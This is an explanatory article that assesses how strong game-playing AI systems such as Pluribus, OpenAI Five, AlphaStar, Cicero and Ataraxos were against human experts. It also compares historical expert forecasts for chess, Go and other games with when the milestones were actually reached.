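Pluribus learned its blueprint by self-play in eight days, using less than $150 of computing. During a hand, it searched only a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, it assumed that each player could follow the blueprint or one of three variants, which folded, called or raised more often. This steered it away from strategies that work only if opponents never adjust. Before acting, it also calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets revealed little about its actual hand.

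The table gives the win rates from the program's side. The first two standard errors are rough estimates based on Libratus's p-value, and the Pluribus results use AIVAT.

| Test | Hands | Program's win rate (mbb a hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico against four professionals, 2015 | 80,000 | below −90 | about 50 |
| Libratus against four professionals, 2017 | 120,000 | +147 | about 40 |
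| Pluribus against five professionals at a time, 2019 | 10,000 | +48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Darren Elias | 5,000 | +40 | 22 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | +25 | 20 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | +5 | 10 |

Thirteen professionals took part in the 10,000-hand test, with five playing each day for 12 days. Pluribus's margin has a p-value of 0.028, but this comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only luck in the program's favour. The usual two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb, which just includes zero. Without AIVAT, the standard error would have been about 80 mbb, and luck could easily have produced the same margin.

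Loeliger's result is the most direct evidence on whether Pluribus was superhuman, because many people consider him the best in the world at six-player cash games. He lost by only half a standard error, so he may have been Pluribus's equal or slightly better. Pluribus met the match test against a group of elite professionals, but there is little evidence that it was stronger than the best of them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, still presents Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus as the leading results in poker.

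### OpenAI Five and a restricted Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and can see only the parts of the map near the team's own units. A game takes about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions in that time. It learned by playing against itself, facing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest.

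*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists OpenAI Five's games against strong human teams. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two of three games to Team Secret. Later that month it lost one game each to Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends at The International, the world championship. From October it won every game on the list: three against Team Lithium, four against SG Esports, three against Alliance and, on April 13, 2019, two against OG, the reigning world champions.

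A team would win two games in a row against an equal opponent a quarter of the time, so the 2–0 score against OG is weak evidence by itself. The twelve straight wins are better evidence, because a team would manage that against equal opponents only about once in 4,000 tries, though OG were the only reigning champions among the opponents.

The rules were more restrictive than in normal professional play. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and OpenAI left out items that let one player control several units at once. The smaller pool helped the program in the draft, when teams take turns choosing heroes before the game. Seventeen heroes give 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the program's chance of winning with each one in advance. The full pool would give about 22 quadrillion. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate of its chance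 of winning rose from 53% to 65% after OG's first choice. Professionals learn to draft from the full pool, so the restriction probably hurt OG more than it hurt the program.

OpenAI Five also received all the visible information at once, while a human has to click around the map to find it. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical human responding to a visual cue. Berner and colleagues doubt that the difference in information access affected the comparison much.

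From April 18 to 21, OpenAI let the public play against the program. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams accounted for its 42 losses. Anyone could enter, so the record is better evidence of the program's reliability than of a lead over the best teams. Facebook AI notes that programs in other games had sometimes done well at first and then lost once people found their weaknesses. The public had only four days to look for weaknesses in this one.

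During training, OpenAI tracked OpenAI Five's strength with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. A program playing at random was rated 0, a simple scripted one was rated about 105, and the version that beat OG was rated 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. But the reference players were all programs, so we can't tell from these ratings when OpenAI Five passed the best humans. It met the match test in April 2019, but only for the restricted game. OpenAI then trained a new version, called Rerun, which won more than 98% of its games against the old one, but Berner and colleagues list no matches between Rerun and human teams.

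### AlphaStar's speed and its rank

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, after an earlier win over his teammate Dario Wünsch. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, written for AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2020) notes that MaNa seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. He concludes that AlphaStar was broadly at a high professional level and not necessarily stronger than MaNa. His summary still ends the period from "beginner to superhuman" in 2018, although his argument doesn't support calling AlphaStar superhuman.

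The 2018 games led to a dispute about AlphaStar's speed, because a player who controls units faster and more precisely in a fight can win with a worse plan. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar gave fewer commands per minute, on average, than professionals do. Critics replied that in short bursts during battle it gave commands faster than any human could, and that many of a professional's commands are redundant clicks. AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map without moving a camera. Korzekwa says the comparison depends on the task, and that AlphaStar looks weaker if it may not give commands faster than a human can.

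In 2019, DeepMind tested a later version of AlphaStar with a camera view and a cap on its rate of actions. Playing humans anonymously on StarCraft II's official online ladder, it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of ranked players. It did not surpass the best humans. Out of 100,000 ranked players, 200 would be above the 99.8% mark, including the top professionals. AlphaStar was therefore at the top of the human-level range and met neither test. Berner and colleagues likewise describe its play as "professional-level".

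A program for Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game with hidden information, has since met both the match test and the rating test, which AlphaStar's results never did for StarCraft II. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

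### Cicero: negotiation or tactics?

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each move and may break any promise, and all their orders take effect at once. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Meta reported that it averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, while its human opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. Cicero also placed in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

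These results show that Cicero played at a human level. Average players in an online league are a modest standard, and a system in the top 10% can still rank below some people. Cicero therefore met neither the match test nor the rating test.

Later work suggests that Cicero won more by tactics than by negotiation. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but had trouble with deception and persuasion. In a 200-game tournament without messages, two versions of Diplodocus, another Meta program, had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. *AI Finds A Way* credits some systems with superhuman play at variants of Diplomacy. But a variant without messages leaves out negotiation, the skill that drew researchers to the game, so success there doesn't show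 that Cicero is superhuman at the full version.

### Stratego in 2025

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform, which is still a human-level result. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion quoted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), expected it to do very well at the world championship too.

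*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) went further with Ataraxos, a system trained by self-play for a few thousand dollars. One of its networks learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples several likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates its candidate moves in each, and shifts its choice toward the moves that do best.

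Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew four and lost one. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, compared with 58 for Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. If the two had been equally likely to win each decisive game, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 would have been about 1 in 3,900. This probability is approximate because players and their methods change from game to game.

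The format also gave Niemeijer a fair chance to find weaknesses. He had time to prepare between games, earned $100 for each win, and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees of the 2025 world championship, who varied in strength. Ataraxos clearly meets the match test, with better evidence than AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, though a weakness like KataGo's could still go undetected in twenty games.

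## What experts predicted, and when it happened

Early AI researchers expected a computer to win the world chess title decades earlier than one did. Many later researchers expected Go to take longer than it did. The errors below use the match test's dates, which are 1997 for chess and 2016 for Go. The rating test would move chess to 2006, and AI Impacts prefers 2017 for Go.

### Chess: thirty years early, then on time

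In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". He and his colleague Allen Newell published the forecast the next year. The predicted date was 30 years too early by the match test and 39 years too early by the rating test. If programs in 1957 played at about 800 Elo, they were some 2,000 points below a world champion, so they would have had to gain about 200 points a year to meet Simon's date. Programs on the Swedish list later gained about 50 points a year.

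Simon had no rating trend on which to base his forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, quotes histories of the field that suggest two reasons for the optimism. Some researchers thought playing great chess required the same general principles as all other intelligent behavior, and some expected to learn fairly soon how people think.

In 1968 David Levy, then the chess champion of Scotland, bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that he wouldn't lose a match to a computer within ten years. Two leading AI researchers, John McCarthy and Donald Michie, took the other side. Levy won, and then won a second bet covering five more years. McCarthy and Michie were therefore at least five years too early, even though beating Levy was a much easier task than beating the world champion.

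Levy describes these bets in *The Games Computers Play*, an article he wrote for HuffPost UK a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. He says that soon after the second bet he published an article predicting that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. This was correct by the match test and nine years early by the rating test. He was partly lucky, because Deep Blue won narrowly.

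Ken Thompson, a computer chess pioneer, erred in the other direction. He recalled that participants at a computer chess championship in about 1980 had to guess when a program would beat the world champion. Nearly everyone guessed far too early a date, but Thompson guessed 2011. His guess was 14 years too late by the match test and five years too late by the rating test.

### Was Go "at least a decade away"?

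When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a computer was at least a decade away from beating a professional on the full board without a handicap. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post from the same week, said experts had predicted at least another ten years before a computer could beat one of the elite professionals. AlphaGo had not yet done that, since Fan was a 2-dan.

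Silver and colleagues cite three works for the claim: Jonathan Schaeffer's 2000 survey of game programs, Martin Müller's 2002 survey of computer Go, and a 2014 magazine article. The two surveys are too old to show what experts expected in 2015. They predate Monte Carlo tree search, and a ten-year forecast made in 2002 would have run out in 2012. They may also not be independent, since Schaeffer wrote in 2001 that a Go program of world-championship strength would take "many decades" of work, citing Müller. If "many" means at least three, the forecast date was at least 15 years too late.

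Both men had become more hopeful by 2014. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) reported that progress had slowed in the past few years but said they believed programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters, without giving a date. After the Fan Hui match, Schaeffer still expected Lee to beat AlphaGo, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

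Alan Levinovitz wrote the third work, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), for *Wired*. He asked Rémi Coulom, who created the Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic. The claim that Go was "at least a decade away" therefore rests mainly on one programmer's reluctant guess, which was a rough central estimate rather than a minimum.

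Levinovitz also mentioned Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, as a warning against such predictions, because Hsu had made much the same ten-year prediction in 2007. Hsu's date of 2017 turned out to be almost exactly right, but he was wrong about the method. He expected the search techniques of chess programs to succeed and thought Monte Carlo methods "won't play a significant role".

Researchers were surprised in January 2016, though. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go*, collected reactions on the day of the announcement. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, said researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", and the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said many experts had not expected it within a decade. These remarks are better evidence of widespread surprise than the three citations, but neither researcher said how many experts were surprised. People asked about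 a breakthrough on the day it is announced also have some reason to stress how unexpected it was.

### The late forecasts and the close ones

Other people had given dates, and they disagreed widely. The table measures them against AlphaGo's win over Lee in March 2016.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | about 2017 | 1 year late | Judgment |
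| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year early | Trend |
| Audience at the Turing centenary | 2012 | mostly 2022 or later | 6 years late or more | Show of hands |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years late | Judgment |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years late | Trend |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | 2020 at the latest | Correct | Judgment |
| David Levy | 1990s to 2016 | about 2035 | about 19 years late | Judgment |

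Levy's forecast was the worst of these, although he had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He explained in HuffPost UK that strong Go players often can't say why one position is better than another, so he had doubted that programmers could extract enough knowledge from them to make fast progress. AlphaGo avoided this obstacle by learning from the players' moves rather than their explanations. Levy also admitted that he had not allowed for someone like Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, taking on the game.

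The 2012 show of hands took place at a celebration of Alan Turing's hundredth birthday that about 33 winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were due to attend. The moderator asked the audience when computers would beat the best humans at Go, starting at 90 years and working down. Several people chose ten years, but only one chose less than ten, and others laughed.

This was a poor way to measure opinion. Thompson had just told the audience his story about overoptimistic chess forecasts. Some people apparently understood "90 years" as "within 90 years" and others as "about 90 years from now". Many never raised a hand, and the audience included people who hadn't won the award. Still, the result suggests that distinguished computer scientists felt safer predicting a date that was too late than one that was too early. That fits Muehlhauser's finding that the field was wary of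 bold predictions for decades because the early hype had failed.

Bowling's group had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a simpler form of poker. At a conference in early 2015, someone asked him how long superhuman Go would take, and he said five years at most. The only record of his answer comes from the person who asked, who published it after AlphaGo had beaten Fan. Bowling had better evidence than Coulom, who spoke in the spring of 2014, because by 2015 two research groups had published neural networks that could win some games against established Go programs without any search.

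### The odds before the Lee Sedol match

On March 8, 2016, the day before the first game, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning. Users of Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February.

If AlphaGo's chance was the same in every game, a 65% chance of winning a five-game match corresponds to a 58% chance of winning each game, or a lead of about 56 Elo points. A player with that lead would win at least four games about 30% of the time, so the 4–1 result wasn't very surprising given these odds. The forecasters were probably unsure how strong AlphaGo was, rather than confident that the two players were closely matched. AlphaGo's games against Fan were the only public ones, and it had had five months to improve since.

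Yudkowsky remembers superforecasters, the best forecasters, giving AlphaGo only about a 20% chance, though he isn't certain. The 65% can't confirm or rule out his figure, because the sites' averages included everyone who took part. Most of the surprise seems to have come earlier, when the forecast on a separate Metaculus question, limited to 2016, reportedly rose from about 20% to about 90% on the news of the Fan Hui match. Even the 20% before that news was a forecast for a single year, which is much more optimistic than a belief that the milestone was a decade away.

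### The 2016 survey of researchers

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a much broader group, which gives better evidence of what a typical expert thought than quotations and shows of hands. They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey ran in May and June 2016, just after the Lee match.

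The survey covered 32 milestones, and each respondent was asked about four of them, chosen at random. Only 24 people answered about StarCraft II, 37 about poker and 42 about Go. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported when the average reached 50%.

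The two ways of asking gave different answers, though they should have given the same one. The table compares the combined waits with the separate medians from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

| Milestone | Combined wait for a 50% chance | Median wait, when asked for years | Median chance within 10 years, when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years | 3 years | 70% |
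| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 6 years | 5 years | 70% |
| Beat the best Go players with human-sized training | 17.6 years | 8.5 years | 10% |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years | 10 years | 50% |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 years | 4 years | 90% |

The two groups differed widely on Go. One group's median respondent gave a 50% chance within 8.5 years, while the other's gave only a 10% chance within ten years. The 17.6-year figure combines these conflicting answers, so it is far less precise than its decimal point suggests.

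**Poker.** Respondents were asked when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and their combined forecast points to about January 2020. Pluribus beat professionals in results published in July 2019, so if that counts, the forecast was about six months too late. Pluribus played six-player cash games, whereas the World Series main event is a tournament, in which players' stacks grow and shrink and anyone who loses all their chips is out. Pluribus never entered a tournament. But luck matters so much in a single tournament that "well enough to win" is a fairly low bar, and one of Pluribus's opponents, Chris Ferguson, had won the main event. The milestone was probably feasible by 2019, though nobody demonstrated it in the form described.

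**StarCraft II.** The forecast was for mid-2022. According to AI Impacts, the full question was about a program that beats the best players at least half the time "given a video of the screen", a condition missing from the paper's list of milestones. AlphaStar did not reach this milestone in 2019, three years before the forecast date, because it didn't beat the best players. It also received much of its information as a list of units and their properties, which is easier to use than video.

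**Go.** Just after AlphaGo had beaten Lee, researchers forecast that it would take about 17 more years, until around the start of 2034, for a program to beat the best humans at Go after training on only as many games as those humans have played. The question put Lee's lifetime total at about 50,000 games and AlphaGo's self-play at about 100 million, or 2,000 times as many. AlphaGo's win therefore doesn't meet the condition, and a win by a larger self-play system wouldn't either.

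None of the survey's 32 milestones involved Dota 2 or Diplomacy, so its results don't show whether OpenAI Five or Cicero arrived earlier than researchers expected.

The survey is also difficult to score because it asked respondents to call a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab chose to. A public result proves that a task was feasible by then, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab tried.

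### What had happened by 2022

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) checked the 2016 forecasts against events. The respondents' answers implied that 3.92 of the milestones would be reached by January 1, 2022, with a 95% range of 1 to 7. Zhang and colleagues counted two as reached, both in games: poker, by Pluribus, and Atari, by DeepMind's Agent57 in March 2020. Two is within the range, so the count doesn't show that researchers were too optimistic overall.

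Respondents predicted later dates for both of the milestones that were reached. This is partly a selection effect, because milestones reached in the first few years will mostly be ones that came sooner than expected. Respondents expected the milestone for Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, to be reached first, by about 2020. A new survey in 2019 moved the date to late 2022, and the milestone was still unmet when Zhang and colleagues published in June 2022. The annual Angry Birds contest had drawn mainly academic labs, which have less computing power, so a larger lab might have reached the milestone if it had tried.

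The size of the error also depends on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the respondents' curves, whereas Grace and colleagues had averaged them. Using the median moved the 2016 forecast for poker from early 2020 to mid-2021, and the one for Atari from about 2025 to late 2033. The Atari forecast was therefore five years too late using the average and more than thirteen years too late using the median. People who responded in late 2019, about six months before Agent57, still predicted 2024 for Atari.

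Respondents to the 2019 survey predicted when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", a wording that makes forecasts much easier to score. Their forecasts implied that 1.65 milestones would be reached by January 2022, and one was. The survey left out the StarCraft II and Go questions, so it doesn't show whether AlphaStar changed researchers' minds about either.

### Did extrapolating the trend beat intuition?

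Grace and colleagues cite a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Go seems at first to fit this pattern. In 2011 Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. His date was one year too early, while the date predicted by Coulom, who knew the field at least as well, was about eight years too late.

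But Bostrom, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, also used a trend. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that amateur-level Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in about a decade, which implies a gap of roughly ten dan. The handicap record implies a much smaller gap, since Zen's four-stone win in March 2012 put it only about 3½ stones from the top. Counting each of the nine professional ranks as a full step would give a gap of about ten, but on computer-go.info's scale those ranks together span less than three stones.

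We can use the handicap record to test what careful extrapolation would have given. Starting from Zen's win in March 2012, the forecast depends on the rate of progress:

- At 0.7 stones a year, the average since 1997, a gap of 3½ stones closes in five years, in March 2017.
- At one stone a year, it closes in September 2015.
- At 1.5 stones a year, the pace of 2008–2012, it closes in mid-2014.

All three dates are within two years of AlphaGo's win over Lee, and much closer to it than the guesses of Coulom and Levy. But we chose the method in hindsight, and it would have worked less well nearer the event. The best programs still needed four stones in March 2015, so the same calculation made then would have given September 2018 if the handicap fell by one stone a year, and March 2020 if it fell by 0.7. The handicap hadn't fallen at all in the previous three years, so someone who extended only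 that trend would have predicted that programs would never catch up. Yamashita did well partly because he made his forecast before the standstill.

Coulom and Yamashita both based their forecasts on the record of small teams, and neither forecast explicitly addressed what a company with Google's resources could do. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled a meeting about a year before AlphaGo where experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress. A good forecast in 2014 would have needed to estimate both how fast programs were improving and how likely a rich company was to take up Go.

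We can't judge from the surviving quotations how forecasters did on average. DeepMind had a reason to quote experts who thought superhuman Go was far off, since that made its result more impressive. The forecasts by Yamashita and Bowling are known largely because someone who thought the surprise was overstated looked for counterexamples. Only two trend forecasts are on record, one very good and one poor, so the case for extrapolation rests mostly on the handicap calculation. That calculation suggests that in 2012 anyone who measured the gap in handicap stones had good reason to expect superhuman Go within about five years, and that most experts who gave later dates hadn't made the calculation.
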